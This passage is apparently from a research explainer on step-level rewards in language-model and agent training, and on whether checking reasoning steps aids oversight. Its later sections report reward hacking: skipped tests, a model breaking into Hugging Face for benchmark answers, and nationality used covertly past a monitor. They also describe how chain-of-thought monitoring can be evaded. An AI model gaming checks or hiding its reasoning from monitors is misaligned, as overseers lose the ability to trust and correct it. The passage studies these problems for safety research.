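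The accuracy gain also can't be attributed to finer feedback alone, because the step reward uses a written solution to every problem, while the outcome reward uses only the last number in that solution.

Agents can game simple rules too. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The rule scored an action 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier action with the same result, and 1 otherwise. Actions that scored 0 soon became rarer, but the agent looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for an agent trained with GRPO and no step reward. Each figure comes from a single run.

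Trained PRMs have subtler weaknesses. When Agrawal and colleagues combined a PRM's step scores into one reward and trained a model on it, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets, where the PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions. Step rewards are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where few solutions earn an outcome reward.

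### Minimum scores, progress and gates

A method called PURE gives each line the minimum of the scores from that line onward, instead of their sum. Suppose a PRM scores the flawed bakery solution 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Line 1 would get a credit of 4.2 from the sum but 0.1 from the minimum. Extra lines can't raise the minimum, so the model can no longer get more credit by padding its solution.

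Using the lowest step score as the reward has the opposite weakness. It favors short answers, because each added line can lower the reward but never raise it. Two safe remarks that each score 0.95 earn a higher reward than a full solution whose hardest line scores 0.8. A developer still needs an outcome reward to make the model finish the problem.

When each step is rewarded for how much it raises the chance of success, padding a solution with restatements earns nothing because they leave that chance unchanged. A model also gains nothing overall by making a mistake in order to correct it, since the correction only restores the reward that the mistake lost. Both results depend on how accurate the estimates of progress are.

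Agrawal and colleagues instead restrict when the PRM has any influence. Their method, VeriGate, uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every attempt fails, it gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards,

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps in attempt $i$. It then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation.

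They prove that a model gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the sums for a problem in the same way. The proof does not cover padding an attempt with extra steps. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps and another has nine, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. The sums run from 1.5 down to 0.5 in the short attempt and from 4.5 down to 0.5 in the long one, and they average 2.125 overall. Training then discourages every step of the short attempt and encourages the first five steps of the long one, although all twelve steps have the same score. The gate limits this effect to problems where every attempt failed.

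VeriGate raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. *ReCode* found a similar benefit in programming experiments from a gate that worked the opposite way, counting the reasoning score only when the program passed its tests.

### Step credit without step labels

Rollouts can provide credit for each step during training without a PRM. VinePPO samples continuations from the boundaries between reasoning steps and uses the change in success rate across each step as that step's advantage. This credit comes from the current model's actual outcomes, so there is no learned judge to exploit, but the model must generate many continuations that are used only to estimate the credit.

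PRIME gets its step credit from a second language model $\phi$, which learns only from the correctness of final answers. The score of a whole attempt is a sum over its tokens,

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training makes this sum high for right attempts and low for wrong ones, and each term then serves as the reward for its token. A token that $\phi$ considers twice as likely as the reference model does earns $0.69\beta$. Because the labels are final answers, developers can keep updating $\phi$ during training, which partly meets DeepSeek's objection about retraining. However, like any step rewards fitted to totals, the terms can still give credit to the wrong tokens.

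An older approach is reinforcement learning with a critic, a model that predicts an attempt's final score partway through. Changes in its prediction determine how much credit each step gets. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for command-line tasks trained this way. The reward, given at the last token, is the number of test assertions the agent satisfies. This is partial credit for a finished attempt, and only the critic distributes it over the steps, though the paper calls it a dense process reward. The agent completed 27.9% of the tasks in Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

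To reduce the cost of rollouts, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, test only one short passage in a successful attempt. Their method, ProVer, works as follows:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones at the same task and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
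2. The system restores the environment as it was just before and just after those turns, and the agent continues eight times from each point.
3. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before, the system adds the difference to the advantage of the tokens in them.

If two of eight continuations started before the passage succeed, and six of eight started after it do, the bonus is 0.5. The language model is used only to choose which passages to check, and the credit each one gets is calculated from outcomes. The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and questions that require document searches.

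| Method | Source of step credit | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | None | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | Outcomes after states that recur across attempts | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| SPO-chain | Rollouts from fixed boundaries | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| SPO-tree | Branching rollouts | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| CriticSearch | A language model's verdict on each action | 54.3% | 62.3% |
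| ProVer | Rollouts around one chosen passage | 59.4% | 64.4% |

In the second row, GRPO received as many extra attempts as ProVer uses for its measurements, and they did not help. Rollouts at fixed boundaries, the method in the table most similar to VinePPO, hurt the smaller model and barely helped the larger one. The choice of passage also mattered. When Jung and colleagues chose it at random, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% on WebShop, below the 45.7% of ordinary GRPO. The judge did not have to be very strong, since using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge led to better agents than using GPT-5.4 on all three tasks.

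With ProVer, the 4-billion-parameter model generated 2.4% to 16.8% more text than with GRPO. On ALFWorld, a ProVer training step took 3.7 minutes, compared with 3.4 for GRPO and 6.7 for SPO-chain.

Eight continuations give a noisy estimate of a passage's effect, and ProVer keeps only the positive estimates. If a passage has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time either way, the estimate still comes out positive 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.1. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

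### The same feedback at different levels of detail

A process reward model (PRM) usually adds new information as well as assigning credit more finely. Two sets of experiments come closer to separating these effects by comparing the same feedback applied to whole attempts and to individual steps.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues worked with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular problem. They had GPT-5 write the criteria by comparing right and wrong solutions. Some criteria describe steps a good solution should contain, some describe known mistakes, and some describe optional extras such as a second method. In the standard approach, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), a language model checks the criteria and combines the results into one reward for the whole solution. In their step-wise version, the judge also names the step that each criterion concerns. With $d_{k,i}$ for the total rubric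 reward of step $k$ in attempt $i$, the advantage is roughly

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for step $k$ across the attempts.

On six mathematics benchmarks, the step-wise version beat RaR by 3.57 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. It also did best on three of four programming benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

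RaR also taught the model to revise and recheck its work endlessly, because visible effort raised the rubric score. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of its attempts got stuck in such loops, compared with 26.5% for the step-wise version. The step-wise version also keeps the rubric reward separate from the outcome reward, which may explain part of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of scoring each step. Its formula compares steps with the same number across solutions, although step 2 may be a multiplication in one solution and a restatement in another. However, training collapsed without this normalisation.

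In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison using agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated applications and a program checks the final state. One task, moving a wake-up alarm and switching off two others, has three checks. The researchers ran the checks after every turn and based the turn's reward on the change in the share that passed. An agent therefore earns nothing for reading the list of alarms, and nothing overall for switching an alarm off and on again.

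Each turn gets credit for its own progress and all the progress that follows. The three checks are worth half a point in total, so if an agent moves the first alarm but switches off only one of the others, its first change gets 0.33 and its second gets 0.17. Looking at the list just before the first change also gets 0.33, so training does not discourage the agent from gathering information.

| Where the credit goes | 4B | 9B | 35B |
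|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Outcome only, best of four methods | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
| Progress added to the attempt's total | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress credited to turns | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Progress spread over tokens | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

The methods in the third and fourth rows score attempts in the same way, so the difference between their results comes from crediting progress to individual turns. This difference was 6.1 points for the smallest model and 2.2 for the largest. Dividing the credit further among tokens gave no consistent benefit, which makes sense because the checks contain no information about single tokens.

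Discounting, a common setting in reinforcement learning, wiped out these gains for the two larger models. It multiplies the credit for a turn by a fixed factor for every turn that follows. With a factor of 0.95, a turn followed by 20 others gets only 36% of the credit for the final outcome, so training favours short attempts. The scores fell to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%, the last two well below ordinary GRPO. Most of the losses were on medium and hard tasks that need many turns.

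### A general-purpose model as the step judge

Fan, Zheng and colleagues used the rule that failed on ALFWorld as a control for DM-PRM, a method that works much better. For each action, they ask a commercial model whether it made progress towards the task, given everything the agent had done before, and the model returns a probability for yes or no. The method needs no step labels and no training of the judge. It also gives credit to actions when every attempt in a group fails, as happened in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of the first 16 on WebShop.

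The credit for an action is

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the judge's probability and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all actions in the group.

This formula backfired on WebShop, although the judge's answers were reasonable. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones. Training therefore taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, fixed the problem.

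The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with three methods, before and after adding the judge's credit.

| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

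GiGPO and GraphGPO derive step credit from outcomes by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. They close most of the gap on ALFWorld without a judge, so adding one helps them much less than it helps GRPO. States recur often in ALFWorld's simulated houses, unlike in written reasoning, because the houses have a limited number of rooms and objects.

The judge cost less than $20 per training run and took under 2% of the training time. Its answers are not independent of the outcome, because the researchers give it the result of each attempt. But on ALFWorld, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in its scores than the outcome did.

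These gains may come from the judge's knowledge as well as from rewarding individual steps. The judge presumably knows more about households and shopping than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its training data are unknown. Having the same judge give one score per attempt would help separate the two effects.

### Model size, task length and rare successes

The measured gains from step credit are smaller for larger models in all four comparisons that test more than one size.

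| Method | Compared with | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Outcome rewards | About 20% (1.5B) | About 12% (7B) |
| ProVer | GRPO | 5.4 points (2B) | 4.3 points (4B) |
| Step-wise rubrics | One rubric score per solution | 3.6 points (8B) | 2.8 points (32B) |
| ProCredit | Best outcome-only method | 4.1 points (4B) | 0.2 points (35B) |

Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models' higher success rates. When a model succeeds more often, fewer groups consist only of failures, so outcomes provide more of the information that step credit would add. If this is right, step credit should help large models again on tasks they rarely complete. Results on their harder test set support this only weakly. Step credit's lead over the best outcome-only method was 3.9 points at 4B, 0.7 at 9B and 1.4 at 35B, but the largest model's results varied by about four points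 between runs.

Results on ALFWorld fit the same explanation. In familiar rooms, step credit added 23.7 points when GRPO alone reached 66.3%. With newer models, ProVer added 6.7 points to a starting score of 84.1% and 4.5 points to a starting score of 93.8%. Part of this decline in gains is unavoidable, because a model at 93.8% can't gain more than 6.2 points.

The benefit of step rewards depends less consistently on task length. On WebShop, DM-PRM helped GRPO most when the agent had to select three product options, adding more than 20 points. But step rewards also added ten points on GSM8K, where most solutions take only a few steps. The reference solutions there supplied information that the final answers lacked.

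Exact feedback on partial work may keep helping as models grow. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a program verifier that gives reasons for its results, so the model gets more detailed feedback than a pass or fail. Training raised success on DafnyBench from 66.1% to 93.5%, with gains at every model size tested. The system also includes an audit against cheating and a separate model that specialises in proofs, so the detailed reward is only one possible cause of the gains.

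The largest model in the four comparisons by size has 35 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The training runs are also short. ProVer's took 100 steps and DM-PRM's took 150, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In runs this short, a step reward that only speeds up early learning can look the same as one that improves the performance a model eventually reaches.

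## Whether step checks make models safer to oversee

Accuracy is only one reason to check steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued in 2022 that step checks would also make capable models safer, and OpenAI made a similar case in its 2023 statement on mathematical reasoning. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An outcome check rewards whatever passes it, including work that defeats its purpose.
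2. People can judge the steps of a task even when they can't judge its outcome.
3. If people approve of every step, they will also approve of the model's behaviour as a whole.
4. Checking steps costs little capability, or even adds some.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers can't turn a goal like "cause no side effects that people would object to" into a measurement, so they use a substitute, such as a score or a rating, which doesn't fully separate good results from results that only seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect more capable systems to raise the score by whatever route is easiest, which could eventually include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

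Milder cases already occur in training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a reasoning model that had to complete unfinished software so that all its tests passed. In one attempt, the model added a short function that skipped every test. A check for failed tests alone would accept this. In the same training run, the model discovered two tricks that worked in nearly all of its environments, and each one spread until staff noticed it and fixed the flaw that allowed it.

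A step check could have caught the skipped tests when the model made the edit, since a task about writing missing code gives no reason to skip all tests. OpenAI compared two automatic monitors for such hacks, one that read only the model's actions and one that also read its reasoning. The second caught far more, partly because the reasoning often contained explicit plans, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise says that reading a model's reasoning may be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone.

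A more serious case followed in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The benchmark score alone would have looked like a success. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, adds in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside the scope of their task. Checking each step against a list of forbidden actions could therefore have missed the break-in, and checking whether each step belonged to the task would have been more likely to catch it.

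These cases support the premise about outcome checks, but they don't settle which kind of supervision to use, because models game step rewards too. Step checks help only where a bad step is easier to recognise than a bad result.

### When people can judge steps but not outcomes

This premise matters most for work whose outcome comes too late to help, such as long-range forecasts. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had unfolded in space, because its deployment plan and modules were well understood. Their main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. For each study, a reader can ask whether it addresses the question, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is low. Someone with the right training can check these answers without waiting to see how the supplements work.

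Checking steps only works if someone can divide the task into short steps that make sense by themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this division the fundamental problem in building systems supervised this way. Engineers have had decades to work out how to do it for spacecraft. There may be no agreed list of steps for forecasting a new policy's effects over 30 years, because competent forecasters may disagree about what to consider.

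Checking steps also takes expert time. One reader of Ought's essay objected that limited human supervision may be better used to specify the outcome. This objection is strong for code. A rule that every test must run and no test file may change would stop models from skipping tests in all later attempts, whereas a person reading steps has to look for skipped tests every time. The objection is weak for forecasts, because no specification makes the outcome arrive sooner.

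Models can also produce more work than people can read. OpenAI considers it impractical for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. Mills quotes a similar view about the Hugging Face incident, that people can't realistically monitor agents without using more AI. People must then trust a model's judgement of the steps, and even the best of the 20 judges on *AgentProcessBench* mislabelled nearly a fifth of them.

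A judge may also lack the skill to recognise a good step. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as "Move 37", that top players at first thought was a blunder. Those players would have rejected it in a step check. Accepting such a move is safe in Go, because the final score measures success exactly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where the measure might be flawed. A baffling move that leads to a high score could then be a good strategy that people never found or a bad one that the measure fails to detect, and people may be unable to tell which.

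### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Even a skilled judge who reads every step can miss a problem that lies in how the steps combine. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get high reward.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. The model can write ten tests that all use prime numbers and expect the answer "yes". Each test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes all ten.

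Step rewards don't prevent this if training adds them up. Suppose the model earns 1 for writing correct, varied tests and 0.7 when its program passes 70% of them, for a total of 1.7. With the ten easy tests, it earns 1 for correctness and another 1 when the program passes them all, for a total of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the rewards that follow, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. Some of the methods that worked best for assigning credit to an agent's steps do the same, because they credit each turn with all later progress.

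Farquhar and colleagues propose to stop that flow of credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), has two parts. "Myopic" means that training rewards each action only for what it earns immediately. "Non-myopic approval" means that an overseer looks ahead and adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. In a simplified notation, with $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, the two methods maximise

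$$\text{ordinary RL:}\quad r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t} r(s_j, a_j)\Big], \qquad \text{MONA:}\quad r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. In the example with prime numbers, both sets of tests earn 1 at the first step, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the easy set. If the overseer also values coverage, the varied set wins.

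According to a theorem in the paper, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by impressing the overseer, but not by preparing a trick for later.

### What the MONA experiments showed

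Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, each with a deliberate flaw in the reward. Both methods received the same rewards on the two language-model tasks, so the difference in results there comes only from whether training credited each step with the rewards of later steps.

| Task | Possible hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Correct tests that are too easy | Higher measured reward, but worse on independent tests | Lower measured reward, but better on independent tests |
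| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide | Pass on the nationality without naming it | Scored higher than should be possible without using nationality | Scored about as high as is possible without it |
| Push one block into a hole under a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one block |

In the camera task, an agent that plans over the whole episode prefers the hack because it earns more. The agent earns 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and the episode ends when the camera sees a block fall in. The intended solution earns 0.90 if it takes 10 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks earns 1.75 if it takes 25. The approval in this task came from a policy that pushes in a single block, so moving a block in front of the camera earned little approval. Even when the researchers made the approval quite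 inaccurate, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task properly without hacking.

How the approval is produced matters more than its accuracy. On the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with rollouts. A frozen model made the decision, and its result was used as the approval for the summary. The hack came back because the trained model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen one. The approval must therefore reflect whether a step seems good in advance, not what it leads to. This rules out rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which are one of the cheapest ways to supervise steps. A developer who wants the safety benefit has to get judgements from people or from models that don't see the outcome.

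These demonstrations are small. The two tasks with language models had only two steps each, and the longer task was a simple grid. To leave room for improvement, the coding prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, which the researchers think affected learning in subtle ways. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that contains the expected answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do serious damage, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

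### Whether written reasoning shows how a model got its answer

A check on an agent's action, such as sending an email, examines what the agent actually does, while a check on written reasoning examines text that may omit what determined the answer. Such an omission hardly matters in a proof, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But it matters a great deal when people read the reasoning to learn what a model is trying to do.

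The loan task clearly shows how a model's text can mislead. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. The model was still basing its loan decisions on nationality, through summaries that a reader would probably have approved.

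The penalty doesn't seem to be why the model used nationality without mentioning it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the result was much the same. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision was enough to make it use the information anyway.

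Written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, gives two reasons why it might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. A Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A longer chain of dependent steps has to go through the written text, which acts as working memory. A model therefore can't do a sufficiently hard task without writing something down, and by default people can read what it writes. The second is propensity, the habit of thinking out loud even on tasks that don't require it. Necessity is more dependable, because a model can lose a habit. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes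 the limits of that habit.

Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Mills reports that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though OpenAI says it did not intend this.

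Models may also be gaining control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, while better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps. From these two imperfect measures, OpenAI concludes that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they scale. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Approval of every written step is therefore weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than it was in 2023.

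### Rewarding reasoning or reading it as evidence

Developers can train a model to write better reasoning, or they can read its written reasoning as evidence of what it is doing. These uses conflict because training on the reasoning can make it less informative.

An invented example shows how rewarding clean-looking reasoning could mislead a developer. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80% of the cheating. The developer sees cheating in 4% of attempts and misses it in 1%. The developer then rewards reasoning that looks clean. Cheating falls to 3% of attempts, but the monitor now catches only 10% of it, so the developer sees cheating in 0.3% of attempts and misses it in 2.7%. Detected cheating has fallen by more than 90%, but total cheating has fallen by only 40%, and undetected cheating has nearly tripled.

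OpenAI favoured rewarding reasoning directly in 2023, but in March 2025 it accordingly changed its advice and recommended that developers of leading reasoning models not apply strong supervision directly to the chain of thought. Pachocki explains that if training rewards only the results of the reasoning, it creates no direct incentive to write reasoning that hides bad intentions. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make that reasoning presentable, and has since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process".

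The rule is hard to follow in practice. Agents now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool calls, and Pachocki notes that developers have to supervise many of these. Developers can also break the rule by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

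Leaving the reasoning text out of the reward may not be enough either. Korbak and colleagues warn that training pressure on final outputs can also change the reasoning, because the same network usually writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a flawed outcome reward as another cause of uninformative reasoning. Gaps in an outcome check can therefore both reward the wrong work and make the model's account of that work less useful.

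Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could greatly improve a model's behaviour, and say that developers might then reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability. The conflict also arises only from rewarding reasoning text, so a developer can still reward an agent's actions or run a program that checks its progress. Ranking finished solutions with a PRM doesn't change the generating model, so it puts no pressure on the model's reasoning unless the developer then trains the model on the top-ranked solutions.

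Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative rather than for looking good. Reasoning gets a higher reward when it has high mutual information with the model's own output, which means that reading it makes the output easier to predict. If a model is going to cheat, reasoning that gives no hint of this gets a lower reward. The method needs no monitor or labels, so it doesn't teach the model what a monitor objects to. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had previously made less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from ordinary models. Reasoning can predict an output without describing what caused it, so the method makes reasoning better evidence but doesn't make it a full explanation.

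### The cost in capability

Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method its alignment tax. A high tax discourages developers from using the method. OpenAI said in 2023 that process supervision had a negative tax, meaning it improved performance, at least in mathematics. But its experiment only ranked finished solutions, and OpenAI said it was unknown how far the result would generalise. In later training experiments, crediting individual steps often improved results, but by less for larger models.

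Stuhlmüller and Byun were less optimistic about performance. They concede that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that it replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. They expect teams that start with separate, understandable components to face strong pressure to adjust all of them to improve the overall score, after which no component has a clear meaning by itself. They also expect outcome-based systems to be harder to abandon than process-based ones. One reader doubted that developers would resist the pressure at all.

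MONA almost by definition gives up some reward, because it rules out strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. A Go program trained this way would be unlikely to find Move 37. Whether lower reward means worse results depends on the outcome measure. In Go, or in a proof that Lean checks, a higher score is a better result, so the restriction reduces real ability. On the test-writing task, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the flawed measure but wrote better programs. Developers can also compromise by letting training look a few steps ahead, which usually makes the agent more capable but reward hacking more likely.

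Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose hacks people can't detect, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could mostly detect and fix. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was steadily diminishing, and that confidence in monitoring would increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, a method that gives up some capability to keep a model's plans understandable could let developers deploy systems they would otherwise have to hold back.
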